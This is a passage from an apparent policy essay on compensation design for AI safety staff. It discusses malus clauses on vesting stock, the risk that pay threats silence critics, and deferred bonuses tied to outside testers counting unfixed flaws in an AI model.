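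Safety staff already wait for much of their pay, since stock vests over several years and OpenAI's 2025 award ran for two. A company could make part of this stock subject to malus without adding any delay. That would be cheaper than a new bonus, but riskier for people who speak up. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how a threat to someone's stock can discourage criticism. Even the UK practice of freezing pay during an investigation could be misused, because a company could stop a critic's pay by opening an investigation. The contract should allow malus only for specific failures, such as hiding a flaw or closing alerts unread, and someone outside the company should decide whether to apply it.

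Deferring a bonus gives an engineer a reason to keep repairing an AI model until the payment date, whereas the manager in the bank model can't improve her work once she has done it. Suppose the company asked outside testers to examine the AI model after 12 months, and deducted $5,000 for each known flaw still open and each new one they found. The careless engineer could earn back most of her bonus by spending the year finding and fixing her mistakes, and she would have no reason to hide a flaw that she could repair in time. She would still need enough working hours to do this, so the bonus of the engineer's manager should depend on the same test.
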